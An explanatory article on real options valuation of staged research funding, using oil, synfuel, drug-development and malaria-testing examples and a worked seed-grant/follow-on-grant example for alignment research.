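# Real options valuation of research projects and staged funding commitments

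## Research grants as options: the basic ideas

Real options valuation is a method for valuing flexibility. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a later step in a project, such as starting, continuing or enlarging it. Companies use the method for oil leases, mines, factories and drug development. It also suits research funding, because the money is often paid in stages. A funder starts with a seed grant, a small payment intended mainly to find out whether a research direction deserves more. After seeing the results, the funder can choose whether to make a larger payment, the follow-on grant. The freedom to decline has a value, which is sometimes large enough to justify a seed grant that would otherwise look like a poor investment.

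### From shares to research

The vocabulary comes from the stock market. A call option on a share gives its holder the right to buy the share at a fixed price on a fixed date or, for some options, at any time up to that date. For example, an investor might pay $3 for an option to buy a share at $55 six months from now. The share is the underlying asset, $55 is the exercise price, and the date six months away is the expiry. If the share is worth $70 on that date, the investor buys it for $55 and gains $12 after subtracting the $3 paid for the option. If it is worth $40, the investor doesn't buy it and loses the $3. At expiry, the option is worth S − X or zero, whichever is greater, where S is the value of the share and X is the exercise price.

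In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, the economist Stewart Myers (1976) extended the idea of options from shares to ordinary business assets. He argued that when investors buy a company, they pay partly for the chance to make good investments later, which the company may decline when the time comes. He therefore treated a growth opportunity as a call option on a real asset, with the later investment as its exercise price. The abstract of the journal version (1977) contains the phrase "real options".

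Kensinger (1980), in *Budgeting Capital for R & D*, described funding research as buying an option to exploit whatever product might come out of it. Graham Mitchell and William Hamilton brought the idea to research managers in a 1988 article, "Managing R&D as a Strategic Option", which McGrath and Nerkar list among the works that use options reasoning to complement older ways of judging an investment. The comparison works partly because developing a new product costs little compared with launching it worldwide, as Pennings and Lint (1997) point out in *The option value of advanced R & D*. A company can therefore treat its research budget as a small payment for the right to decide later whether to spend a much larger sum.

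A grant maps onto the share option like this:

| Term | Share example | Research grant |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $3 | The seed grant |
| Exercise price | $55 | The cost of the follow-on grant |
| Underlying asset | The share | The worth of the completed research direction |
| Expiry | Six months from now | The date after which nobody can use the results |

Research grants resemble share options only loosely in some respects. A contract fixes the exercise price of a share option, whereas the cost of finishing a piece of research is an estimate that may change. The expiry date is even harder to define. Kensinger set it at the point when the first research money runs out, which is when a funder would normally decide about a follow-on grant. But the funder could decide later, and the option expires only when the results have become useless. Kensinger also admitted that his model leaves out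 indirect benefits, such as the know-how a laboratory needs to respond to someone else's breakthrough, and that a company relying on the model alone could reject projects it ought to accept. Nobody trades completed research directions on an exchange, so it is doubtful whether the formulas that traders use for share options apply to grants at all (discussed in the section on valuing research that has no market price).

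### Net present value

The older way of judging an investment is by its net present value, or NPV. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, so an analyst first discounts future sums to their present value. For someone who can earn 8% a year safely, $108 next year is worth $100 now. NPV is the present value of what a project will bring in minus the present value of what it will cost. By this method, a company should go ahead with a project if its NPV is positive and reject it if its NPV is negative.

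Trigeorgis's *Real Options* gives the example of an oil project that costs $104m to build. In a year it will be worth $180m if the oil price has risen or $60m if it has fallen, and the two are equally likely. The average is $120m, which is worth $100m today when discounted at 20% to reflect the risk. The NPV is therefore −$4m, and a company that had to build now or never would reject the project.

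A simple NPV calculation can undervalue a project that has stages. Suppose a laboratory can spend $1m on a prototype and then $9m on a plant. The plant will be worth $16m if the prototype works and nothing if it fails, and the chances are again even. If the laboratory commits to both stages at the start, the plant is worth $8m on average and the plan costs $10m, so the NPV is −$2m, ignoring discounting. But the laboratory would build the plant only if the prototype worked. It would spend $1m for certain and then, half the time, spend $9m to get $16m, so the project is worth half of $7m, less $1m, or $2.5m. This is $4.5m more than the first answer because the laboratory has a one-in-two chance of saving $9m.

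An analyst who computes NPV for a single fixed plan undervalues any project that its owner can stop, because the calculation counts spending that the owner would avoid by stopping. The review article *Real R&D options* (2004) likewise criticizes traditional discounting for treating projects as if they would go ahead as planned whatever happened.

This criticism concerns how people use NPV, and analysts can answer it without abandoning the method. Trigeorgis defines "expanded" NPV as ordinary NPV plus the value of the options, which here is −$2m plus $4.5m, or $2.5m. *Investment Opportunities as Real Options* (Luehrman, 1998) shows that ordinary NPV and option valuation give the same answer once a company can no longer put off its decision. An analyst who draws out both branches of the prototype example and averages them has already counted the option's value, even without calling it an option.

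The option method also depends on good inputs. Kensinger criticized discounting on the grounds that research is hard to value in advance, since people do it precisely because they don't know what they will find. Yet his own model needs an initial estimate of what the finished product would be worth. A funder who has no idea what a research direction might be worth can't value an option on it.

### Three conditions

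Splitting a payment in two creates a valuable option only under certain conditions, the first of which is that the holder cannot recover the money once it is spent. If the laboratory could return its $9m plant for a full refund, it could build at once and return the plant if the product failed, so spending $1m on a prototype first would be a waste. Grants meet this condition easily because money spent on salaries cannot be recovered. Irreversible spending is also the starting point of *Investment under Uncertainty*, the 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck that Sundaresan and Wang (2007) call a standard textbook treatment of real options.

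There must also be uncertainty, and it must shrink before the larger payment is due. If the plant were certain to be worth $8m, the same average as before, no one would pay $9m for it, and the right to build it would be worthless. The right has value because the plant could be worth either $16m or nothing, and the laboratory can build in the first case and decline to build in the second. Kensinger drew the general conclusion that the greater the uncertainty about what research will discover, the more the research is worth. This holds only if the laboratory learns which case it is in before it pays the $9m. If the prototype behaved the same way whether or not the product was going to work, the laboratory would again have to choose based on the average, and the uncertainty would add no value. Great uncertainty about a research direction therefore supports a seed grant only if the grant can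 reduce that uncertainty.

Lastly, the holder must be free and willing to act on what it learns. This is trivial with a share option but not with real assets, a point on which Myers based his theory of debt. For example, a company might be able to spend $10m to acquire something worth $13m, but owe its creditors $5m, payable out of the proceeds. The shareholders would put in $10m and keep only $8m, so they would refuse, and the company would miss a good investment. Similarly, a foundation that has promised all of next year's budget to others may hold a valuable option but be unable to exercise it.

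*What Is Not a Real Option*, by Adner and Levinthal, addresses the opposite failure, which is continuing to pay when one should stop. They argue that a sequence of investments is not in itself a real option, and that the decision to abandon becomes less structured the more a firm's own exploration changes its choices. Research is especially exposed to this problem because a failed experiment nearly always suggests a variation, and a funder who always pays for the variation is paying in instalments without an option to stop. Firms can reorganise themselves to make stopping more definite, but Adner and Levinthal think a firm that does so may make too little use of what it discovers along the way. I don't see how a theory of grants can avoid that trade-off, which recurs in every attempt to write stopping rules for exploratory work.

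### Stopping, expanding and waiting

Trigeorgis's oil company holds several options at once, and three of them matter for grants.

The option to stop is the right to end a project after a stage and save the remaining cost. The company explores first. If the reserves turn out small, or the oil price has collapsed, it never pays for the roads and the processing plant. The literature calls this the abandonment option, and sometimes includes under that name the right to sell off used equipment. A funder gets little from the second kind, since a half-finished research project has hardly any resale value. What it saves is the follow-on grant. (The right to refuse a follow-on grant and the right to make one are the same right, which is why the table above can treat it as a call.)

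The option to expand is the right to invest more than the original plan required if things go well. The company might design its plant so that a further $40m would raise output by half. It would spend the money if the plant were worth $180m, because the extra output would be worth $90m, but not if the plant were worth $60m, because the extra output would be worth only $30m. Trigeorgis adds that a first project can look unprofitable alone and still be worth doing, because later and better projects could not start without it.

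The option to wait, or deferral option, is the right to postpone the first payment while learning from events. The company has a one-year lease, so it need not decide today about the project with an NPV of −$4m. It can watch the oil price for a year, build if the project is worth $180m, and let the lease lapse if it is worth $60m. Building at once would give up that choice, which Trigeorgis counts as a further cost of investing early. The company can learn without spending anything on the project because the oil price changes whether or not it builds. But if a funder's uncertainty shrinks only when somebody does the research, the funder learns nothing by waiting unless somebody else pays for it.

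### Gates

While finance professors were working out how to value such options, product development managers were developing a similar practice. Robert Cooper's Stage-Gate process divides the work from idea to launch into stages, with a gate before each one. At each gate, senior managers choose among "go", "kill", "hold" and "recycle", and a "go" comes with the money and staff for the next stage. In *The Stage-Gate Model*, Cooper compares this to five-card stud poker, where the bets grow as the players see more cards. He dates the name's first appearance in print to 1988.

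The team knows in advance what it must bring to the gate, and the managers judge it against set criteria. Both practices carry over to grants. Cooper also insists that a gate is a decision about future money and should not turn into a progress meeting. The equivalent in research funding is the go/no-go review, a scheduled decision to continue or stop based on criteria the funder wrote beforehand. Agencies such as DARPA, the US defense research agency, build their programs around these reviews.

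Cooper cites one benchmarking study in which 88% of US firms that develop new products used the process, and another in which about 54% of firms worldwide used it or something similar. He owns the trademark in Canada and Europe and his page advertises related services, so his claims about its success deserve some suspicion. Wide adoption shows that companies hold gate meetings, but it is much weaker evidence that they kill projects at them.

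### Alignment research and the standing example

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of it is mathematical theory, and much of it consists of experiments on existing models, such as attempts to read a model's internal computations or to supervise a model on tasks that people cannot easily check. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay for much of this work themselves. Outside the companies, the money comes from philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), smaller funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small groups, and governments, including the British government through its AI Security Institute. These outside funders receive proposals from two or three people with an unusual idea and very few results so far more often than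 the companies do.

The standing example is a proposal of that kind, with invented figures:

- The direction has a 10% chance of being workable.
- If it is workable and someone completes it, it is worth $12m to the funder. If it is unworkable, it is worth nothing.
- The seed grant costs $0.2m.
- The follow-on grant, which pays for completing the direction, costs $2m.

A funder can take the two costs from a budget. The 10% is a guess, but the funder could compare it with its record on earlier grants. The $12m is the least firm of the four figures. The finished work would have no customers or revenue, so the figure can only reflect how much the funder thinks the result would matter. The example also doesn't specify how reliably the seed grant would separate a workable direction from an unworkable one, or for how many more years anyone could use the result.

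## The option to stop: valuing a project stage by stage

The value of a seed grant depends on what the funder would do with the results, so the funder uses backward induction, starting from the last decision. It works out its best choice at the final stage for each thing it might know by then and puts a value on each of those situations. It then uses these values to judge the choice one stage earlier.

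### The standing example solved

The last decision in the standing example is whether to pay $2m for the follow-on grant. Assume for now that the seed grant reveals whether the direction is workable. (Real results are less reliable, as the next section explains.) If the direction is workable, the funder pays $2m for something worth $12m and gains $10m. If it is unworkable, paying would lose $2m, so the funder stops and the remaining value is zero.

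One stage earlier, the funder doesn't know which of these situations it will end up in. It has a 10% chance of $10m and a 90% chance of nothing, which is worth $1m on average. After subtracting the seed grant, the whole plan is worth

−0.2 + 0.1 × (12 − 2) = $0.8m.

A funder that skipped the seed grant and paid the $2m at once would get 0.1 × 12 − 2, or −$0.8m, on average. The staged plan is worth $1.6m more. It adds the $0.2m seed grant but avoids the $2m payment nine times out of ten, which saves $1.8m on average.

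If a funder gives seed grants to ten such directions, the grants cost $2m in total and, on average, nine lead nowhere. The tenth gets a $2m follow-on grant and produces $12m. The funder spends $4m and makes a net gain of $8m, even though 90% of the directions fail.

The 10% is a guess, so it helps to know how far off it could be without changing the decision. The seed grant breaks even when the chance of a workable direction is 2%, because 2% of $10m is $0.2m. Paying the $2m at once breaks even only at about 17%. Between those figures, the funder should try the direction only if it can stop after the seed grant. Above 17%, the seed grant still saves money on average, but the saving shrinks as the chance rises. At 90%, the funder has only a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a wasted $2m, which is worth $0.2m, exactly what the seed grant costs. Above 90%, the funder should skip the test.

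The $12m is even less certain than the 10%, but the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on it. With the other figures unchanged, the seed grant pays for itself as long as a workable direction is worth more than $4m.

### A test for two stages

After the oil embargo of 1973, the US government considered subsidizing synfuels, meaning liquid fuels made from coal. Much of the debate was over whether to launch a crash program to produce one or two million barrels a day. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* (1981), Weitzman, Newey and Rabin argued that the government should instead ask only whether the next stage was worth paying for. They begin with a small example that yields a general test.

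A project's reward has two parts. Completing the first stage reveals the first part, which is either above or below its average by an amount σ₁, with even odds. Completing the second stage reveals the second part in the same way, with a smaller spread σ₂. The stages cost K₁ and K₂, and the owner collects the reward only after completing both. If R is the expected total reward, an owner who has to commit to both stages should go ahead when R is greater than K₁ + K₂. An owner who can stop after the first stage should go ahead when

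R + σ₁ > 2K₁ + K₂.

The owner always pays K₁. Half the time, the first stage disappoints and the owner stops. Otherwise, the owner pays K₂ and expects a reward of R + σ₁. The plan's expected value is therefore −K₁ + ½(R + σ₁ − K₂), which is positive exactly when the inequality holds.

K₁ counts twice because only half of all first stages succeed, so each success has to cover the cost of two. K₂ counts once because the owner pays it only after good news. The σ₁ on the left is the amount that good news adds to the expected reward. σ₂ does not appear because the owner learns the second part of the reward after making the last payment, when there are no decisions left to make.

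The laboratory from the previous section, with its $1m prototype and $9m plant, passes this test. The expected reward and the spread are both $8m, so the left side is $16m and the right side is $11m. Half the difference is $2.5m, the value found in that section. The standing example doesn't have even odds, but the same reasoning applies if the 2 becomes a 10, since each success has to pay for ten seed grants. The $12m reward after good news has to exceed 10 × $0.2m + $2m, which is the $4m threshold again.

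Weitzman and his co-authors warn that when a project stops after its first stage, K₁ looks wasted in hindsight, even though the option to stop there made the project worth starting.

### Continuous review

Most projects offer more than one chance to stop. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, took this to the limit by supposing that the funder reviews the project continuously. Their rule needs only three inputs:

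- m, the expected benefit if someone pushed the project all the way to completion, before subtracting costs
- s, the standard deviation of that benefit, which measures how far it could fall from m in either direction
- C, the expected cost of the work that remains

The benefit can be negative, for example when a new technology turns out worse than the one it would replace. The funder should continue if

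C ≤ s × φ(m/s) / (1 − Φ(m/s)).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The right-hand side is the average of all the outcomes above m on a bell curve with its centre at zero and a spread of s. That is an accurate description but not much of an explanation, and Weitzman and colleagues concede that there is "no simple or heuristic story" behind the formula. Its behaviour is easier to follow. When s is close to zero, the rule becomes the ordinary test that m should be at least C. As s grows, the funder can accept a lower m. For a project with $2m still to spend, the formula gives these cutoffs:

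| Standard deviation of the benefit (s) | Lowest expected benefit worth funding (m) |
|---|---|
| $0 | $2.0m |
| $1m | $1.6m |
| $2m | $0.6m |
| $2.5m | about $0 |
| $4m | −$2.1m |

The cutoff reaches zero when s is about 1.25 times C. At m = 0, the bell curve has a height of 0.399 and half its area on each side, so the right-hand side of the rule is 0.399/0.5 × s, or about 0.8s. The funder should therefore continue if C is no more than about 0.8s, which means s/C is at least about 1.25.

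A project with an expected benefit of zero can be worth funding, because the funder doesn't have to accept the benefit when it is negative. Suppose the funder paid for every stage and looked at the result only at the end. Half the time the benefit would be positive and average 0.8s, and the rest of the time the funder would discard the result and get nothing. The average over both cases is 0.4s, which covers the cost C if s/C is above 2.5. A funder that reviews the project as it goes does better, because it can stop when the results are bad, before it has spent the whole of C. In this model, reviewing along the way halves the s/C the project needs.

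A project that passes in this way may still be unlikely to finish. As the remaining cost shrinks, a negative cutoff rises towards zero, so a project that starts right at the cutoff has to produce better results than expected to continue. Results that only match expectations are enough only when the cutoff is positive, so for a long shot, a stage that leaves expectations unchanged can be a reason to stop.

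The formula assumes that the benefit follows a bell curve, which is reasonable if it is the sum of many small, independent results. It also assumes that the funder can stop at any moment, and that the standard deviation falls in proportion to the remaining cost, so a project with half its cost left has half its original standard deviation. Roberts and Weitzman further assume that the stages come in a fixed order and that the project yields no benefit until they are all complete.

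That last condition doesn't quite fit the running example, where the funder could skip the seed grant and fund the whole direction. The seed grant is more like a seismic survey, which an oil company can skip if it wants to drill immediately. For optional tests like this, Roberts and Weitzman find that information is most valuable when the two final choices look equally good. The seed grant's value likewise peaks at 17%, where a follow-on grant made without the seed grant would exactly break even.

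### The synthetic-fuel study

Weitzman and his co-authors applied the rule to coal liquids using data from mid-1980. The government would spend $10bn on subsidies, enough for three to five full-sized plants, each using a different process. They estimated that this would reduce the standard deviation of the fuel's eventual cost by $10 a barrel. If the results were good, an industry producing a million barrels a day would start up ten years later and run for 325 days a year. They discounted future benefits at 5%, after inflation.

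With these inputs the cutoff is $11 a barrel. The government should continue as long as it expects synthetic fuel to cost no more than $11 above the price of oil, even though an industry would lose money on every barrel if an estimate of $11 proved right. The cutoff is this high because the program costs little compared with what the government might learn from it. The $10bn is equivalent to about $2.50 for each barrel the industry would produce, after allowing for interest and the ten-year delay. The standard deviation of $10 is about 4 times that, far above the ratio of 1.25 at which an expected benefit of zero is enough to justify continuing.

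The estimated cost of the fuel was $44 a barrel: $25 for coal and other running costs, $9 for the plant, and a $10 allowance for overruns. Oil cost $30, so the premium was $14. The decision depended on the premium in 1990, and if that was still going to be $14, the government shouldn't have spent anything. If only $12 of the cost rose with the oil price, the project would be worth starting as long as oil prices rose by more than 1.5% a year after inflation. If half of the cost did, oil prices would have to rise by more than 3.2% a year. The article describes such increases as plausible and recommends starting, on the understanding that the government would stop if a disaster occurred or if its expectations failed to improve for some time.

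The sensitivity results are less reassuring than the article suggests. Five of the nine tested combinations of subsidy and standard deviation give a cutoff of at least $11. A given percentage change in the standard deviation moves the cutoff more than the same percentage change in the subsidy, but the standard deviation was also one of the hardest inputs to estimate. The researchers couldn't get it from the literature, so they inferred it from published remarks, data on other energy projects and private conversations with energy specialists.

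The cutoff also depends heavily on how often the project is reviewed. With a single review at the end of the program, all nine cutoffs fall by more than half, and the cutoff for the main inputs is about $3.40. The researchers suspected that three or four chances to stop would be nearly as good as continuous review, but didn't show it. A funder that plans one go/no-go review between a seed grant and a follow-on grant shouldn't use a cutoff that assumes continuous review.

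Building five demonstration plants would not have helped anyone predict the oil price, which was the largest uncertainty. In *A Financial Analysis of Synthetic Fuel Technologies*, Majd (1979) separated the technical problems of building at full scale from outside risks such as new regulations, delayed permits and the world oil price. He concluded that the technologies would be profitable only if oil prices rose very rapidly over the next five or six years and then stayed high. Weitzman and his co-authors treated the oil price as fixed in their model, but real oil prices fell during most of the 1980s.

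### How much stopping saves in drug development

Drug development suits this kind of calculation because the stages are standard and most candidates fail. After laboratory work, a company tests a drug for toxicity in Phase I, looks in Phase II for evidence that it works, and runs large trials in Phase III before applying for approval. In *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations*, Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues (2026) value a drug by backward induction, starting with the value of an approved drug. At each earlier stage, they multiply the value at the next stage by the chance of reaching it, discount it for the time it takes, and subtract the cost of the current stage.

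For drugs from smaller listed companies, they estimate that an approved drug is worth $2.16bn. At the start of laboratory work, the chance of failure and the long delay reduce this to $88m. The expected cost of development is $38m, which leaves $50m. The expected cost is low because the cost of each trial is weighted by the chance that the drug reaches it.

They estimate how much the option to stop saves compared with committing to every stage in advance. About 93% of candidates never win approval, and Phases II and III account for about 80% of the total cost, so they multiply the two to get a saving of 74% of the committed cost. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it overstates the saving because it treats every failed drug as if it had failed before Phase II. Many drugs fail during Phases II and III, after the company has paid for those trials.

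Their own data allow a better estimate of the saving from stopping. About 46% of candidates reach Phase II and 16% reach Phase III, so the company avoids the cost of Phase II for 54% of them and of Phase III for 84%. If the two phases cost the same, this saves about 55% of the total cost, and drugs that never reach Phase I add a little more. The difference affects the conclusion. If stopping saves 74%, an expected cost of $38m implies a committed cost of about $146m, and a company that had to commit in advance would lose heavily on a drug worth $88m. If stopping saves 55%, the committed cost is about $85m and the company would roughly break even.

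The committed plan is only a baseline for comparison, since nobody would run a Phase III trial of a drug that had already proved toxic. Against the same baseline, the option to stop saves $1.8m out of $2.2m in the standing example, or 82%. This percentage is higher than either figure for drugs because the seed grant costs so little and, for the moment, is assumed never to give a wrong result.

### When the assumptions fail

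Roberts and Weitzman assume that a small amount of work changes beliefs only slightly, and they leave aside research that can produce a sudden breakthrough. The running example is such a case, since the research direction is worth either $12m or nothing. Its expected benefit is $1.2m, with a standard deviation of $3.6m, and the two grants cost $2.2m in total. Their formula values the project at about $0.5m, compared with $0.8m from backward induction. The formula assumes that spending the first 9% of the budget removes 9% of the standard deviation, whereas a perfect seed grant removes all of it for the same money. With only two or three decisions to make, a funder can draw the decision tree and solve it without the formula.

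The rewards of speculative research are usually skewed, unlike a bell curve. Webster, Fisher-Vanden and colleagues (2015), in *Should We Give Up After Solyndra?*, model research into energy technologies and find that more early research on the costlier technology is justified as the variance and skewness of the returns increase. They also find that poor early results don't always justify stopping funding. In *Project Management Under Risk*, Huchzermeier and Loch (2001) add corrective action to the options of stopping and continuing, so managers can also change the project's course partway through.

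Assuming that the spread falls in proportion to the remaining cost is a convenient compromise. Roberts and Weitzman defend it partly on the grounds that "so little is known" about how research reduces uncertainty, and they cite two economists who disagreed about whether the spread falls faster or slower than the remaining cost. In aircraft development it probably falls faster at first, because wind-tunnel tests on small models reveal a lot for little money. The funder can then be lenient early on and strict later. If every stage costs the same and reveals the same amount, the spread falls more slowly, and a project with a quarter of its cost left still has half its original spread. At the start of a long project of this kind, the right to stop adds little and the rule is close to the ordinary NPV test. If the order of the work can change, it makes sense to start with whatever reveals the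 most per dollar.

Costs can be uncertain as well as benefits. In the Roberts and Weitzman model this doesn't affect the decision, because nothing learned along the way helps to predict later costs. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, studies projects where early work does help to predict them. In one of his examples, a first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of finishing a project worth $2.80. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. The expected total cost is $3, so an owner committed to finishing would lose $0.20 on average. An owner who abandons the project if it needs the second phase gains 0.5 × $2.80 − $1, or $0.40, on average.

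The effect is modest unless the uncertainty is very large. In Pindyck's main calculations, the owner can accept an expected cost 50% higher than without uncertainty only if the standard deviation of the cost is about as large as the expected cost. He adds that the effect could be much stronger if the early phases resolve most of the uncertainty.

All of this applies only when spending money on the project itself reduces the uncertainty. Pindyck also considers costs that change whether or not anyone invests, such as wages and the price of materials. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, and next year the cost will either fall to $2 or rise to $4, with even odds. Investing now gains $0.20. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, gains $0.60 on average. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to delay the first payment here, although it was a reason to make that payment in the earlier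 example.

The s in the Roberts and Weitzman rule is therefore only the uncertainty that the work will remove. Uncertainty that would remain after completion has no effect on the decision, and if the work removes none, the rule reduces to the ordinary NPV test. A funder that uses its total uncertainty about a research direction as s will overvalue the option to stop, especially for the most speculative proposals.

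In the running example, if the seed grant removed none of the uncertainty, the funder would always decline the follow-on grant, and the plan would be worth −$0.2m, the cost of the seed grant.

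## What the first stage has to reveal

A funder can learn a lot from a seed grant that has no option value. In the running example, the funder's estimate has to rise from 10% to about 17% before the follow-on grant breaks even. If the best possible result would raise it to only 15%, the funder would decline the follow-on grant whatever the result, so the $0.2m seed grant would have no option value.

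Decision analysts define the value of information as the expected value of the best choice with the information, minus the expected value of the best choice without it. For a risk-neutral decision-maker, they typically state it in money, as *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains. The perfect seed grant in the previous section provided information worth $1m, since the funder's best choice without it was to decline.

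### Hits and false alarms

A real seed grant produces a signal, a result that is more common among workable directions than among unworkable ones. The signal's hit rate is the share of workable directions that give a good result, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unworkable directions that do.

Suppose the hit rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Out of 100 directions like the one in the example, 10 are workable and 7 of those give a good result. So do 18 of the 90 unworkable ones. A good result therefore comes 25% of the time, and 7 out of 25, or 28%, of the directions behind it are workable. Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

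P(workable | good result) = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f) = 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 28%,

where p is the initial chance, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. The other 75 directions include 3 workable ones, so a bad result lowers the chance to 4%.

At 28%, the follow-on grant has an expected gain of 0.28 × 12 − 2, or $1.36m. At 4%, the completed work is worth only $0.48m on average, so the funder stops. The whole plan is worth

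0.25 × 1.36 − 0.2 = +$0.14m,

compared with $0.8m when the signal was perfect. Of the $0.66m that has gone, $0.3m is the cost of missing workable directions (3% of the time, at $10m each) and $0.36m is the cost of funding unworkable ones (18% of the time, at $2m each).

A slightly weaker signal turns the plan into a loss. With a 60% hit rate and 30% false alarms, 33 directions in 100 give a good result, but only 6 of those 33 (18%) are workable, barely above the 17% the funder needs. The information is worth $0.06m and the seed grant costs $0.2m, so the plan is worth −$0.14m.

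With the other figures in the example fixed, the value of a signal in millions of dollars is h − 1.8f, or zero if that is negative. False alarms have the greater weight because unworkable directions are nine times as common as workable ones. A very harsh test can therefore be a good one. A test that passed only a quarter of workable directions and no unworkable ones would be worth $0.25m, enough to cover its cost.

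*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) applies Bayes' rule to drug discovery in odds form, which makes the effect of a series of tests easier to see. Each good result multiplies the odds by h/f, the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a test with a 70% hit rate and 20% false alarms multiplies them by 3.5. A good result can change the funder's decision only if it multiplies the odds by at least 1.8. A test with a 50% hit rate and 30% false alarms multiplies them by only 1.67, so the funder would gain nothing from it even if it were free.

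Scannell and Bosley measure a test's quality by the correlation between its scores and the final outcome. In their simulations, good candidates are rare, and raising the correlation by 0.1 often improves the selection more than screening ten times as many candidates. Their main results assume bell-shaped distributions, and they admit that people in drug discovery might regard a difference of 0.1 as unknowable. But the stronger signal is also the better choice in the standing example, where it yields $0.14m at full price and the weaker one is worth $0.06m even if it is free.

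Repeating a test can add little value. Suppose the funder follows a good result with another $0.2m study that has the same error rates, and the two studies' errors are independent. A second good result raises the chance from 28% to 58%, but the extra study adds only about $0.03m to the value of the plan. If the two studies' errors are identical, the second adds nothing. Scannell and Bosley find that a second test can even lower the share of good candidates among those that pass, if its results agree closely with the first test's but correlate weakly with the outcome.

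### When to skip the test

The weight on false alarms depends on the $12m value of a completed success. If a success is worth more, each missed direction costs more, while a wasted follow-on grant still costs $2m. If it is worth enough, the funder should skip the test and pay for the whole direction at once.

With the stronger signal, testing wrongly discards a workable direction 3% of the time. It also saves the $2m follow-on grant 75% of the time, which is worth $1.5m on average, or $1.3m after paying for the seed grant. The two balance when 3% of the reward equals $1.3m, so the reward is about $43m. Above that figure, paying the full $2m immediately is better than staging. Below about $10m, neither the seed grant nor the full payment is worthwhile. The range between the two limits depends heavily on the hit rate:

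| Hit rate (false alarms at 20%) | Seed grant pays if a success is worth more than | Skip the seed grant if a success is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $13m | $27m |
| 70% | $10m | $43m |
| 90% | $8m | $126m |
| 100% | $8m | never |

Doctors use the same pair of limits to decide whether to order a test. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) calculated these limits for rural Burkina Faso in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, using data on 5,220 patients. Malaria causes only 3.2% of dry-season fevers in children under five, but they concluded that a nurse should treat every feverish child without testing. Untreated malaria kills about 3.7% of the young children who have it, by their estimate, while the drug costs €1 and causes at most one death in 10,000 treatments. The test costs €0.71 and misses some cases. Treating every child gives about 97 in 100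 a drug they don't need, but this is still better than withholding it from the few with malaria whom the test misses.

The margin is thin, because testing stops being worthwhile above 2.8% and some of the inputs are rough estimates. In the rainy season the margin is wide, because malaria causes 63% of these fevers and a negative result wouldn't lower the probability enough to justify withholding treatment. World Health Organization guidelines recommended testing in both seasons.

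Alignment research may resemble the case of the feverish child. A funder who believes that a workable direction would help prevent a catastrophe may value success at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. If success is worth $100m, paying at once is worth $8m on average, while paying for the seed grant and stopping after a bad result is worth $6.3m. Stopping is a mistake because a direction with a bad result still has a 4% chance of success, and 4% of $100m is twice the cost of the follow-on grant.

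A Stanford teaching slide, *Value-of-Information*, gives the standard result that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off. This assumes the decision-maker can ignore the information. A funder that has promised to stop after a bad result cannot ignore one, and at these stakes it would lose money even if the seed grant cost nothing.

### When researchers are scarce

The $43m limit accounts only for the $2m spent on completing a direction. If the funder has plenty of money but few teams able to do the work, the limit should also account for the teams' time, because a team that spends two years on one direction can't spend them on another. Bisoffi and colleagues faced a similar problem with the malaria drug, which was often in short supply. They thought it reasonable to reserve the drug for children, who were much more likely to die without it.

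Suppose a success is worth $100m, many untested directions each have a 10% chance of success, and only one team is available. If the team picks a direction at random, the expected gain is $8m. If the funder instead pays for seed grants until one gives a good result, it needs four on average, costing $0.8m in total. The team then works on a direction with a 28% chance of success, and the expected gain is $25.2m. Wrongly rejecting a good direction now does little harm, because the team can work on another one.

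The seed grants also use researchers' time. If that time is proportional to the money, four seed grants use 40% as much of it as one follow-on grant. Testing then yields a 20% chance of success for each follow-on grant's worth of staff time, still double the 10% without testing. Even the weaker signal gives 14%. Staging remains worthwhile here however high the stakes, because occupying a team sacrifices more when its other possible work is more valuable.

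This works only if there are more promising directions than teams. A funder with one idea and three idle teams is back above the $43m limit and should pay for the whole direction. Even when teams are scarce, the funder need not reject a direction permanently after a bad result. *Dynamic R&D Investment Policies* describes firms that develop several projects at once, concentrate on the leading one, and return to a backup if it does poorly. A direction with a 4% chance of a $100m success is a reasonable backup for a team that becomes free.

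A limited budget has much the same effect as a shortage of researchers. If a success were worth $1bn, any direction with more than a 0.2% chance of succeeding would justify a $2m grant. Nearly every serious proposal might meet that threshold, and no foundation could fund them all. The funder would have to rank them, so a seed grant that helps with the ranking could again be worth its cost.

### Does more uncertainty make flexibility more valuable?

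For share options it does, and research rewards can behave in the same way. If the chance of a workable direction falls to 5% and the reward doubles to $24m, the average is still $1.2m, but the plan with the stronger signal rises in value from $0.14m to $0.19m. (This assumes that the seed grant is just as reliable for the longer shot, which may be optimistic.)

Huchzermeier and Loch tested whether the rule extends to other kinds of uncertainty. In their model, a company develops a product over several stages. At each stage, managers review the product's performance and decide whether to continue, abandon the project, or pay extra to improve the product. Performance moves up or down by chance between reviews. At launch, the company earns a high payoff if the product meets the market's requirement and a low one if it doesn't. The value of flexibility is how much more the project is worth when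 managers can make these choices than when they continue to the end regardless.

They considered uncertainty in market payoffs, budgets, product performance, market requirements and schedules. The case of uncertain payoffs is closest to a share option. Uncertainty about the budget can also make flexibility more valuable, provided managers learn about an overrun while they can still stop the project, as in Pindyck's two-phase project. Uncertainty about performance, requirements or schedules can make flexibility less valuable.

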